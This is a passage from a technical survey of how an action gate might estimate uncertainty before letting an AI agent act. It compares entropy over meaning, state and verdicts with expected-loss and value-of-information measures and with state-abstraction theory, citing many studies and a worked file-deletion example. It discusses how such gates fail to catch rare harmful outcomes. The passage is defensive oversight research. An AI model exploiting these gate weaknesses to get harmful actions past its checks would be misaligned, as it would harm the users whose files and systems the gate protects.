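The share of self-consistent errors also depends on the sampling temperature. *HACK* (2025) found more wrong answers with low semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Tan and colleagues used 0.5, so they probably counted more errors as self-consistent than a gate sampling at 1 would encounter. Raising the temperature does not reliably improve detection. When Pawar and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 1.2, the AUROC of a detector that combined several signals rose from 0.634 to 0.706 on one dataset but fell from 0.700 to 0.461 on another.

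Rewording a question may reveal errors that repeated sampling does not. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that persist under every rewording from those that at least one rewording corrects. It calls the persistent ones confabulations, whereas Farquhar and colleagues use that word for answers that change arbitrarily. A gate could describe the proposed action in several ways and pool the predictions. This would produce some disagreement if an error depends on the wording, but not if it persists.

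A second model offers a more independent check. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. They used this difference to improve a detector trained on a model's internal activations, passing each answer to a second model and combining the evidence from both. On self-consistent errors from a dataset not used to train the detector, the AUROC rose from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. Unlike semantic entropy, this detector requires labelled errors and access to the models' activations.

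Errors may also be harder to flag in long predictions, because a model tends to build on what it has already written. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined false claims in long answers by four models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in a run, and these later claims were almost four times as common. If a prediction starts by wrongly saying that a backup exists, it might then describe, with little sign of doubt, how the backup restores every file. Sampling whole predictions afresh should help somewhat, since another sample may not start with the same mistake.

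### Disagreement without error

Decision entropy can also be high when the world model is correct, if the environment itself is random. Suppose a server randomly fails one request in three, and the user would refuse any request that is going to fail. Even a perfect world model would then have a decision entropy of 0.92 bits, close to the maximum of 1, and drawing more samples would not reduce it. There is still reason for the gate to stop the action, because the disagreement between samples reflects a real risk of failure.

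Random variation that does not affect the decision is more of a nuisance. In the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench, the next observation may be a reply from a simulated customer. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* gives an example where the trained model considers several plausible replies before predicting one. Ten such predictions could all be reasonable yet differ in meaning. Grouping by decision removes this variation if the action remains acceptable under every reply.

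Ambiguity has a similar effect. Pawar and colleagues cite the question of how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, for which 6, 7, 12 and 15 all count as correct because the number depends on the jurisdiction. An instruction such as "archive the old project" may likewise lead to different predictions from the world model because it can be interpreted in different ways. In that case, asking the user to clarify would help more than improving the prediction.

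### Small samples understate the entropy

Entropy calculated from a few samples tends to be too low, and the shortfall grows with the number of possible clusters. A standard approximation for the shortfall is (K − 1)/(2M) nats, where K is the number of possible clusters and M is the number of samples. With ten samples, that is about 0.07 bits for two possible verdicts and 0.29 bits for five possible states. The approximation becomes unreliable when K is close to M or larger.

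McCabe and colleagues found this kind of shortfall when they compared estimates from ten samples with estimates from 100. Across five models, the mean squared error between the two was 0.09 to 0.68 on a dataset with one correct answer per question, and 1.64 to 2.04 on biomedical questions with up to 15 accepted answers. Their correction, which accounts for clusters that have not yet appeared, reduced the biomedical error to between 0.69 and 0.83.

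One part of that correction estimates the total number of clusters from the number that contain a single sample. If M samples form k clusters, and f₁ of those clusters contain one sample each, the estimate is kM/(M − f₁). In the clean-up example, only samples 7 and 8 are alone in their state clusters, so the estimate is 5 × 10/8, or about six states instead of the five observed. For decisions the same formula gives 2.2 verdicts, although only two are possible. The correction makes more sense for meaning and state, where the number of possible clusters is not fixed in advance.

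Using few samples affects entropy values more than how they rank cases. When Pishehvar and colleagues used 3, 5 and 10 samples per question, the AUROC for detecting the small model's errors was 0.791, 0.865 and 0.862. A threshold set with ten samples may still be wrong for a gate that draws five, because the number of samples changes both the maximum possible estimate and how far the estimate tends to fall below the true entropy.

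Decision entropy has the smallest average shortfall, but a single missing sample can matter more. If the world model gives a no-go outcome a 5% chance, ten samples miss it about 60% of the time, and the decision entropy computed from them is then exactly zero.

### The label "misprediction" depends on a criterion too

Testing whether entropy detects wrong predictions requires a rule for when a prediction and the real outcome count as the same. A prediction can be wrong under one criterion and right under another. The next table shows how many of the ten original clean-up predictions would be correct for each of four possible real outcomes, assuming that the real outcome is described in the same sentence as the matching prediction.

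| What the script really does | Correct by meaning | Correct by state | Correct by decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes only the 12 logs | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Deletes the logs and the cache | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Clears every old file; the contract is in the trash | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Clears every old file; the contract is permanently gone | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the three entropies has the same value in every row, because the gate calculates them before the script runs. When the verdict depends only on the compared state, every decision error is also a state error, so a world model's decision accuracy is at least as high as its state accuracy.

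Ko and colleagues provide the closest evidence from actual outcome predictions. In their experiment, the model predicted the type of error correctly more often than the terminal output. It was more accurate on both, and on the program's validation score, when it gave a higher probability to its predicted error type. A confidence score based on a coarse label can therefore help detect errors in more detailed predictions. However, the experiment did not compare different ways of clustering repeated samples.

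How good an uncertainty measure appears can also depend on the label it is scored against. Pishehvar and colleagues scored the same entropies against three labels. The AUROC was 0.871 for the small model's errors, 0.639 for the larger model's errors, and 0.734 for whether switching to the larger model would turn a wrong answer into a right one. A study that reported only one of these figures could make the measure look strong or mediocre.

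An experimenter can easily change both the clustering and the label without meaning to. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* uses the same radius to group an agent's taps on a phone screen and to determine whether a tap matches a decision. A wider radius therefore merges clusters and makes more taps count as matches. If a detector's AUROC changed with the radius, it would be unclear whether the uncertainty measure had improved or the task had become easier.

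### What tests on agents' actions suggest

The closest test of finer and coarser clusters for agents compares actions rather than predicted outcomes. In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three models ten times on each task in ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code that calls the interfaces of simulated apps. They found points where different runs had reached the same state and measured how often the agent took the same action there. They used this agreement to predict whether at least half of the runs would succeed.

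Under the finer rule, two actions matched if they had the same name, such as "go to", and the same arguments, such as "countertop 1". The coarser rule required only the same name. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three models.

| Benchmark | Name and arguments | Name only |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.930 | 0.879 |
| AppWorld | 0.831 | 0.837 |
| WebShop | 0.673 | 0.667 |
| All three | 0.811 | 0.794 |

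The finer rule was better on average, mostly because of ALFWorld. There, "go to" made up 41% to 60% of the steps, and without the destination, very different moves counted as the same. On AppWorld the coarser rule was better for all three models, but by at most 0.011. The agents used between 173 and 227 different commands there, so the name alone already distinguished many actions, and Ma and colleagues suggest that the arguments added minor differences.

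Much finer clusters did badly. When semantic entropy grouped two runs only if their entire action sequences were identical, its average AUROC was 0.632, and only 0.476 to 0.531 on AppWorld. On WebShop, where most runs search, open a product, choose options and buy, agents also sometimes repeated the same unsuccessful steps in every run.

These results suggest that the best level of detail depends on the environment. They do not show which criterion is best for outcome predictions, because Ma and colleagues measured pairwise agreement, not entropy, and predicted the success of a whole task instead of checking what one action would do.

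No published study appears to group the same outcome predictions by meaning, state and decision and compare how well each grouping detects errors. A fair test would score each of the three clusterings against each of the three error labels, giving nine AUROCs from one set of samples. Comparing the clusterings under a fixed label would show which one best detects that kind of error. Cai and colleagues argue that accurate prediction and good decisions are different goals for a world model, which is a reason to keep the labels separate.

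The test would also need a simple baseline. In two runs on artificial arithmetic problems, Pishehvar and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 with semantic entropy. A score based only on the number of digits and operations in each problem reached 0.839 and 0.830 without using a language model. For agents, a comparable baseline could be the number of objects a command names, or whether the command only reads data.

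Liu and colleagues' 400 simulated tool calls already include the true resulting state, but a researcher would still need to add repeated predictions and a verdict for each possible result. Even 400 calls may be too few. If the predicted verdict were wrong for 5% of them, there would be only 20 decision errors, and an AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.13, far wider than the difference between the two rules in Ma and colleagues' tests.

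## Rare but severe outcomes: weighing losses instead of counting votes

The entropy over go and no-go depends only on how the verdicts are split, so it is 0.47 bits whether one sample in ten leads to no-go or nine do. It also counts a predicted loss of a contract the same as a predicted short delay if both lead to no-go. Niu and Zhang's entropy over best actions also leaves out how large the loss from a wrong choice would be.

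### Deciding once for all the samples

The verdict d treats each predicted outcome as certain. But a gate has to choose before the outcome is known, so it needs to compare the loss from refusing with the average loss from acting across all the predictions. Two invented cases show how much this can matter. In both, the loss from refusing is 5, in units that could be minutes of the owner's time, and the loss from acting is zero if the action turns out to be harmless.

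- **Deletion.** One sample in ten predicts that a script will permanently delete a contract, at a cost of 1,000.
- **Restart.** Five samples in ten predict that restarting a server will log out the staff, at a cost of 6.

| | Deletion | Restart |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over verdicts | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Expected loss of acting | 100 | 3 |
| Loss of refusing | 5 | 5 |
| Best choice | Refuse | Act |
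| Expected loss if the outcome were known first | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Value of knowing the outcome | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Entropy ranks the two cases the wrong way round. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 bits would allow the deletion and block the restart, and both choices are wrong. A threshold low enough to block the deletion would also block the restart.

The last two rows show how much knowing the outcome before choosing would reduce the average loss. For the deletion, the gate would act in the nine out of ten cases that are harmless and refuse in the other, for an average loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Without that knowledge, its best option is to refuse every time and lose 5, so knowing the outcome reduces the average loss by 4.5. For the restart, knowing the outcome would only reduce the loss from 6 to 5 half the time.

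When the only options are to act or refuse, a unanimous vote gives the same answer as the average loss, because if acting is no worse than refusing under every prediction, it is no worse on average. With a third option, the lowest average loss can belong to an option that isn't best under any prediction. Suppose the agent could back up the folder before running the deletion script. The backup adds a loss of 1, and restoring the contract from it would add another 8. If the deletion is harmless, running the script directly is best. If it destroys the contract, refusing is best, with a loss of 5 compared with 9 for the backup route. The backup route isn't best in either case, yet its expected loss is 1.8, compared with 5 for refusing and 100 for running the script directly.

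### Generalized entropy and the value of knowing the outcome

Decision theory has a measure of uncertainty that includes the stakes. Let P(o) be the probability of outcome o, and let ℓ(o, a) be the loss from choosing action a when o follows. The generalized entropy of P is the least expected loss that any available action can achieve:

H_ℓ(P) = minₐ Σₒ P(o) ℓ(o, a).

*Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) traces this broader notion of uncertainty to work by the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1962. Some later papers call it H-entropy. Its value is 5 for the deletion and 3 for the restart.

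Shannon entropy is the special case in which the action is to announce a probability for every outcome, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability announced for the outcome that occurs. Grünwald and Dawid show that other losses give other familiar measures. For example, if the action is to name the outcome, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, the generalized entropy is one minus the largest probability. A gate that uses Shannon entropy therefore relies on the logarithmic loss, which doesn't measure losses involving contracts or servers.

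The value of knowing the outcome is the gap between this least expected loss and the expected loss with full knowledge:

V = H_ℓ(P) − Σₒ P(o) minₐ ℓ(o, a).

*One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) defines the values of perception, prediction and communication as gaps of this kind. Under logarithmic loss, knowing the outcome reduces the loss to zero, so the value of knowing it is the Shannon entropy.

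Suppose an action has one harmful outcome, with probability p and loss L, and refusing brings a smaller loss, c. Acting is best when pL is at most c, and the value of knowing the outcome, V, simplifies to the smaller of p(L − c) and (1 − p)c. V peaks at p = c/L, where acting and refusing are equally good. This peak is at 0.5% for the deletion and 83% for the restart, whereas Shannon entropy always peaks at 50%. V also differs between vote shares of 10% and 90%, which have the same entropy. If nine samples in ten predicted the loss of the contract, instead of one in ten, V would fall from 4.5 to 0.5, because refusing would almost certainly be right.

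An action that is certain to destroy the contract has a generalized entropy of 5, the loss from refusing, but its V is zero because a check would reveal nothing new. The gate can therefore use expected losses to choose between acting and refusing, and V to decide whether to check first. If asking the owner adds a loss of 1 and gives a reliable answer, it is worth asking about the deletion but not about the restart. Most checks reveal only part of the outcome, so V is an upper limit on what a check is worth.

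In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated this value for gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid with a key and a locked door. They read the model's probabilities for its current state from its internal activations and inferred how much it valued each state from its choices. They then split the expected shortfall of each chosen action into the value of knowing the true state and the loss from not choosing the best action given the estimated probabilities.

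| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the estimated state | 1.494 | 2.085 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Loss from a poor choice given the estimate | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Total expected shortfall | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Entropy rose while the total shortfall fell, so a reader looking only at entropy would have concluded that the decisions had got worse. These figures are rough, because the inferred values predicted only 45.2% of the model's actions in unfamiliar states, even after reasoning. Still, the third row is a reason to use a fixed rule for the final comparison of losses, since an agent can have adequate information and choose badly anyway.

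### A simulated gate that weighs consequences

In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that make 20 tool calls per task to test the effect of weighing stakes. Of the calls, 58% only read data, 28% made reversible changes and 14% made irreversible ones. A gate could let a call through, verify it, try it in a sandbox or send it to a person for approval. Their method, also called CASEL, multiplies the estimated chance of failure by the estimated consequence, then picks the option with the lowest sum of remaining expected harm and burden of checking.

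The comparison gates ranked calls by one number and gave the highest-ranked calls the strongest check available. All four gates in the table used the same amount of computation. A task counted as harmful if at least one failed call had a consequence of 0.45 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Basis for checking | Harmful tasks | Average harm per task | Calls sent to a person | Tasks with no failed call |
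|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% | 48.8% |
| Consequence | 4.38% | 0.136 | 13.8% | 43.5% |
| Chance × consequence | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% | 46.3% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 8.7% | 47.0% |

Ranking by the chance of failure gave the most tasks without a failed call, because that measure counts every failure equally, but it also gave the most harm. Most of the reduction in harm came from including the consequence, since ranking by consequence alone, with no estimate of uncertainty, more than halved the share of harmful tasks. CASEL's more elaborate rule did not reduce harm further than the simple product did, but it needed about 30% fewer approvals.

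Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each check works instead of measuring it, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a real gate would perform. The ranking of the methods is better supported, because CASEL still did better than the gate that ranks by uncertainty when they halved either set of estimates. With the estimated chances of failure halved, the share of harmful tasks rose to 16.6% with CASEL and 23.4% with the uncertainty gate. With the estimated consequences halved, the shares were 18.8% and 25.9%.

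### Expected loss for generated text

Wang and Holmes apply generalized entropy to text by treating each candidate answer as an action. A similarity score measures how useful an answer would be if another answer were correct. The method samples several answers, finds the candidate with the highest average score against the samples, and uses that candidate's expected loss as the uncertainty measure. If the score is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the uncertainty is one minus the share of samples in the largest cluster, provided the candidates include an answer from that cluster.

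The score can also reflect stakes. For a gate, the loss from relying on a predicted outcome could be the loss from the resulting verdict. Relying on "the script is harmless" would then lead to a loss of 1,000 if the script destroyed the contract, and relying on "the contract will be lost" would lead to a loss of 5. If both predictions are among the candidates, the measure equals the gate's generalized entropy.

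Wang and Holmes tested their method on 1,000 questions from each of five datasets, with ten samples per question. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the answers agreed, so utility in this test meant consistency, not practical harm. They checked calibration by comparing the expected loss with the loss the answers incurred, which doesn't require labelling each answer right or wrong. Their measure was generally better calibrated than a model's stated confidence, except on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common human misconceptions. All the measures they compared could be overconfident when their uncertainty scores were low, which is when a gate would let actions through.

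They also measured how far extra information could reduce the expected loss, by subtracting the least expected loss with extra examples from the least expected loss without them. This resembles V, but with partial instead of full knowledge. They used it to choose which sentences to pass from a translator prompted with four examples to one prompted with 128, which takes more computation. On translation from English into Kurdish and Tamil with two GPT models, this worked better than choosing at random. Choosing by total uncertainty did not always beat random choice, because part of that uncertainty, like that from a server's random failures, remains however much information is added.

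### Grouping outcomes by what the decision would lose

Generalized entropy can also test a grouping by measuring how much the expected loss rises when the gate can no longer distinguish the merged outcomes. Decision clusters pass this test if the gate records the average loss of acting in each cluster. The gate should act on every outcome in the "go" cluster and refuse on every outcome in the "no-go" cluster, so once the cluster is known, the exact outcome would not change the choice. The problem in the deletion case therefore comes from the entropy formula, and the clusters are adequate for that decision.

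*Ideal Abstractions for Decision-Focused Learning* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) presents ORIGAMI, a method that looks for such groupings automatically. It merges two outcomes at a time and adds their probabilities. At each step, it aims to choose the pair whose merger causes the smallest increase in the lowest achievable expected loss.

The effect of merging outcomes on generalized entropy depends on which loss the merged group receives. Poli and colleagues mainly use the worst loss in the group. They prove that merging then never lowers generalized entropy, whereas it never raises Shannon entropy. If the group instead receives the probability-weighted average loss, generalized entropy stays the same, but the gate needs the probabilities of the merged outcomes to calculate that average.

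Using the worst loss avoids this requirement but can make a gate too cautious. If its designers group "staff are logged out" with "the contract is lost" because both lead to no-go, each of the five harmful restart predictions would count as a loss of 1,000. The expected loss of acting would then be 500 instead of 3, and the gate would block a restart that it should allow.

Finding the exact best pair to merge takes a lot of computation, so the main experiments use a shortcut. For each outcome, it calculates the lowest achievable loss if that outcome were certain, then merges the pair whose values are closest. This can combine outcomes that need opposite actions. If refusing incurs no loss when the action would have done harm, a harmful outcome and a harmless one both have a lowest loss of zero, and the shortcut would merge them.

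Poli and colleagues tested ORIGAMI on wildfires in a region of California. A model predicted which of 1,600 locations would have the largest fire in the following week, and a policy chose between a ground crew, aircraft and an indirect approach. The table compares predicting the exact location with predicting a group of locations.

| Method | Correct predictions | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of response | – | 0.820 |
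| Choose the response directly | – | 0.731 |
| Predict the exact location | None | 0.723 |
| Predict one of 5 groups | 67.4% | 0.707 |
| Predict one of 10 groups | 54.2% | 0.701 |

Ten groups were harder to predict than five but led to slightly better decisions, so choosing by accuracy alone would have led to the worse grouping. The gain over predicting exact locations was only about 3%, and the researchers wrote the loss function themselves as a stand-in for expert judgement.

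In another test, they used the groups to choose which image classes to collect more examples of when training image classifiers. Accuracy reached 35.7%, compared with 30.4% for the best rule that collected images from the least accurate classes. Both tests involved learning from limited data, where simpler targets can help a model. Neither shows that the same groupings would improve uncertainty estimates from an existing world model.

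### Measuring how far apart the clusters are

A less demanding change keeps the clusters but counts some disagreements as larger than others. He, Sharma and David (2026) do this for sampled programs in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*. Like Wei and colleagues, they cluster programs by their outputs on shared test inputs, and they use ten inputs. The distance between two clusters is the average difference in their results over the inputs, so programs that differ on one input are much closer than programs that differ on all ten. Two different normal outputs count as a difference of 1, and two crashes with the same error count as 0.6.

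Their first score, based on a measure called Rao's quadratic entropy, is

SDE = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of clusters, pᵢ is the share of samples in cluster i, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between clusters i and j. The second score, DSDE, measures the average distance from the program that the user would receive.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, DSDE reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84 across four models and SDE reached 0.79 to 0.83. Semantic entropy reached 0.61 to 0.69, but it used a language model to form the clusters, so the gap can't be attributed to distance alone. DiffTrust, an earlier method that scored 0.53 to 0.69, is a fairer comparison because it also runs the programs but treats each disagreement as all or nothing. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks often allow several valid outputs, SDE and DSDE fell to about 0.67, even after He and colleagues changed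 the clustering rule to allow for this.

Similar measures exist for ordinary text. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes kernel language entropy as a measure of both the spread within clusters and the distance between them, without strictly dividing answers into groups. The paper also mentions a related score based on each answer's nearest neighbours.

A gate would need a distance that reflects harm. If distance is the share of files that differ, two predicted listings of a 100-file folder that differ only on the contract are 0.01 apart, while two that disagree about 50 cache files are 0.5 apart. If distance is the difference in loss instead, SDE is 0.1 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 90 for the deletion and 1.5 for the restart, so the deletion correctly ranks higher. But SDE would still be 90 if nine samples in ten, rather than one, predicted the loss of the contract. Measuring every distance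 from the harmless outcome fixes this and gives 100 for the original deletion, which is the expected loss of acting.

### What counting has in its favour

Weighing losses requires someone to estimate them, and few owners could say whether losing a contract is 200 times as bad as cleaning up a folder by hand. Rough estimates are often enough, though. If one sample in ten is harmful and refusing the deletion carries a loss of 5, refusing is right whenever the harmful outcome's loss is above 50, so the estimate of 1,000 could be nearly 20 times too high without changing the choice. Zhang and colleagues start from a fixed severity for each tool and adjust it for details such as the number of records or the amount of money, which is easier than estimating a loss for every outcome.

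Counting votes also involves a judgment about how bad the harm is compared with refusing. Allowing an action despite one no-go vote in ten is right only if the harm is at most ten times as bad as refusing. Designers who set that threshold have accepted that ratio for every action, even if they never wrote it down.

Distance and loss may also add little when errors are about equally serious. McCabe and colleagues tested two estimates of how many different meanings a model could produce. The estimates give no weight to losses, but they detected wrong answers as well as or better than many more complex measures, and they are easier to interpret and have fewer settings to choose. Counting suits question answering better than irreversible actions, because the question-answering tests treat every wrong answer as equally bad.

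**Miscalibrated probabilities are a more serious problem, because high stakes magnify their effect.** The share of samples that predict an outcome may be far from its real frequency. Xu (2020), in *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning*, shows that changing the probabilities shifts the expected loss of a chosen action by at most the range of its possible losses times the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability). Suppose a gate estimates a 0.4% chance of losing the contract. The expected loss of acting is then 4, so the gate runs the script. If the real chance is 2.4%, the expected loss is 24, almost five times the loss from refusing.

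Refusing always has a loss of 5 in this example, so its range is zero and errors in the probabilities cannot raise its expected loss. This is a reason to add a safety margin before taking an action with a small estimated chance of severe harm. Wang and Holmes warn that their measure may not outperform simpler ones if the model is badly calibrated. In their translation tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average calibration error of 0.303, compared with about 0.1 or less for the two GPT models, and their method for choosing sentences helped Gemini less than it helped the GPT models.

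**Counting votes and weighing losses both miss an outcome that never appears in the samples.** If the world model gives an outcome a probability of 0.1, the chance that it is missing from ten independent samples is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In the deletion case, the estimated expected loss and the decision entropy would then both be zero, and either gate would let the script run.

How many samples a gate needs depends on the stakes. It needs 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing an outcome with a probability of 10% at least once. But a loss of 1,000 justifies refusing once its probability exceeds 0.5%, and an outcome that rare is missing from ten samples about 95% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take 598 samples.

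A partial remedy is to estimate the missing mass, the chance that the next sample would fall in a new cluster. *SENECA* (2026) gives the Good-Turing estimate, which divides the number of clusters with exactly one sample by the total number of samples. For the clean-up script's file listings, the estimate is 2/10. The gate could assign a cautious loss to this unseen 20%. If refusing has a loss of 5, an average loss above 25 for the unseen outcomes would justify refusing, even if the observed outcomes had no loss.

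*Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) combines this kind of estimate with a measure of how similar the responses are, and finds that accuracy improves mostly at the smallest sample sizes. But the basic Good-Turing estimate is zero when all ten samples fall in one cluster, as they would if every listing were identical and happened to omit the lost contract. The gate could then query the world model directly about whether the script might permanently delete anything of value. This may bring up the rare outcome, but the share of answers mentioning it would no longer estimate its probability, because the question itself suggested it.

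## Outcomes that agree on this decision but not on the next one

Samples 1 and 7 of the clean-up script both lead to "go", but the contract stays in the shared folder in sample 1 and ends up in the trash in sample 7. If the agent's next action is to empty the trash, which holds nothing else of value, that action destroys the contract after sample 7 but is harmless after sample 1. A gate that has kept only the label "go" cannot distinguish the two cases.

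Often the gate can check the trash after the script has run. That doesn't help if the agent proposes both actions in a single command, or has to choose between two scripts based on what each would make possible afterwards.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from rewards, has a body of theory on when an agent can treat two different states as one without choosing worse actions later.

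### When two states may count as one

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. In each state s, the agent takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to the next state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q\*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on, and V\*(s) is the highest Q\* of any action in s.

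*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines a state abstraction as a function that maps each state to a group, much as f maps a predicted state to the variables a gate compares. It lists five conditions, brought together by Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman in 2006, for grouping states. The table gives four of them, from fine to coarse, with the guarantees that the same three researchers report in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Q-learning is a method that estimates Q\* by trial and error.

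| States in a group must share | Planning with the groups | Q-learning with the groups |
|---|---|---|
| The reward for every action, and the chance of moving into each group | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Q\* for every action | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its Q\* | Optimal | May not converge, but its preferred actions are optimal |
| The best action | Can be suboptimal | Can be suboptimal |

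Any grouping that meets one condition also meets those below it. The first condition is called model-irrelevance, and bisimulation is its best-known version. The second is coarser because states can be equally good without having the same chances of moving to each group. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) gives an example with two states in one group, where one has an even chance of staying in the group at the next step and the other always leaves it. Their values are still equal, so merging them does no harm.

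If emptying the trash is the best next action after sample 1 but a mistake after sample 7, the two outcomes fail even the last condition in the table, so every condition would keep them apart. Decision equivalence can still merge them because the go or no-go verdict concerns only whether to run the script, whereas the table's conditions concern what to do afterwards. Huang and colleagues' test of whether an agent would choose the same next action is closer to the last row.

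### Why sharing a best action is not enough

Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, give a small example of how the last condition fails. An agent chooses twice between actions A and B. The first choice works as follows:

- A earns 0 and leads to state P, where both actions earn 3.
- B earns 1 and leads to state Q, where A earns 0 and B earns 1.

The agent should start with A, for a total of 3 instead of 2. B is a best action in both P and Q, so the condition allows merging them. But after merging, both first choices seem to lead to the same place, and B earns 1 more on the way, so the agent starts with B and ends up with 2.

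The merged states can still express the best policy, A followed by B, but they no longer contain the information needed to find it. An agent choosing between two clean-up scripts could make the same mistake. Suppose one script leaves the contract in the folder, while a faster one moves it to the trash, which the agent will soon have to empty to free more space. If both outcomes are labeled only "go", the faster script looks better.

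Hutter shows that the problem can arise even when the agent cares only about the immediate reward. Action α earns 1/6 in state 0 and 1 in state 1, and always leads to state 0. Action β earns 0 in state 0 and 1/2 in state 1, and leads to either state with equal probability. α is better in both states, but the states' values are far apart, at 1/6 and 1. Once the states are merged, the agent compares the actions by their average rewards. Always taking α keeps it in state 0 and earns an average of 1/6. Always taking β splits its time equally between the states and earns an average of 1/4, so the agent would choose β.

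The conditions also differ in which variables an agent can ignore. Walsh and colleagues used a grid world whose state consists of an X position, a Y position, a colour and a counter. Preserving Q\* required both positions and the colour. Preserving the best action and its value required only the positions, and preserving the best action alone required only X. In related tasks with different ranges of colours and counter values, planning with X alone gave a suboptimal policy.

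### Value equivalence

The same idea applies to whole models of an environment. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model needs to be right only about the quantities that planning will use. Let v be a function that gives each state a number, such as how good it is to be there. For a policy π, one step of looking ahead gives

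T_π v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the action follows π. Two models are value equivalent relative to a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result in every state, for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose v is 0 if the contract is permanently gone and 1 otherwise, and the rewards are known. A world model that gives the right chance of losing the contract is then equivalent to the real environment relative to v, even if it is wrong about the cache. Adding a second function that depends on the cache would rule that model out.

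Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the class of equivalent models. With all policies and all functions, only the true model remains, provided it was among the candidates. They also prove that, for |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, the set of transition probabilities that remain possible has at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) dimensions. With 10 states and 4 actions, this set has 360 dimensions before any requirement applies, at most 200 with four policies and five functions, and none with four policies and ten functions.

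*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) later relaxed this requirement. A model needs to give only the correct long-run value of each policy in the set, instead of the correct look-ahead for arbitrary functions. Many models can meet this requirement even when the set includes every policy, and planning with any of them then gives an optimal policy. These models can be wrong about anything that never affects a policy's value, such as the background of an image. But the guarantee can fail if the set omits even one deterministic policy, because that policy may be the only optimal one.

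*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works in practice. MuZero is a game-playing program that plans with a learned model of rewards, values and policies, without predicting the next screen. The researchers trained 20 to 30 copies on each of three tasks: Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the video game Breakout. The model was generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and its error grew as the policy being evaluated differed more from the one that gathered the training data. MuZero's search reduces the effect of these errors by favouring actions to which its learned policy gives high probability, because the model is more accurate for those actions.

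This suggests a risk for gates, though nobody appears to have tested gates for it. If designers choose clusters to suit the agent's usual next actions, the clusters may leave out what matters when the agent does something unusual, which is when a gate is most needed.

### How later decisions bring back the state clusters

A clustering can serve several decisions if each prediction gets one verdict per decision and two predictions go in the same cluster only when all their verdicts match. Adding a decision, like adding a variable to f, never lowers the entropy.

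The next table applies this to the ten predictions for the clean-up script and adds three possible later actions. The owner would refuse each action in one situation: emptying the trash if it holds the contract, restarting a program if its cache is gone, and sharing the folder with a client if it contains the new report.

| Decisions that the clusters must serve | Clusters | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
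| Run the script | 1–7 with 9–10; 8 | 0.47 |
| Also empty the trash | 1–6 with 9–10; 7; 8 | 0.92 |
| Also restart the program | 1–3 with 9–10; 4–6; 7; 8 | 1.69 |
| Also share the folder | 1–3; 4–6; 7; 8; 9–10 | 2.17 |

After four decisions, the clusters are the same as those from comparing full file listings. The cache and the report seemed irrelevant when the only decision was whether to run the script, but each matters for something the agent might do next.

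The more later decisions a clustering has to serve, the closer it must therefore come to state equivalence. This follows from the definitions, but how quickly it happens for real agents is an open question. The clusters need not capture the complete state of the environment. If no later decision depends on the script's exact finishing time, f can leave it out, for the same reason that a proper value-equivalent model can ignore an image's background.

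Designers should be careful about dropping variables one at a time. Jong and Stone point out that if two variables record the same fact, each is irrelevant as long as the other remains, but dropping both loses the fact. For example, a file's location might appear both in a folder listing and in a log of moved files.

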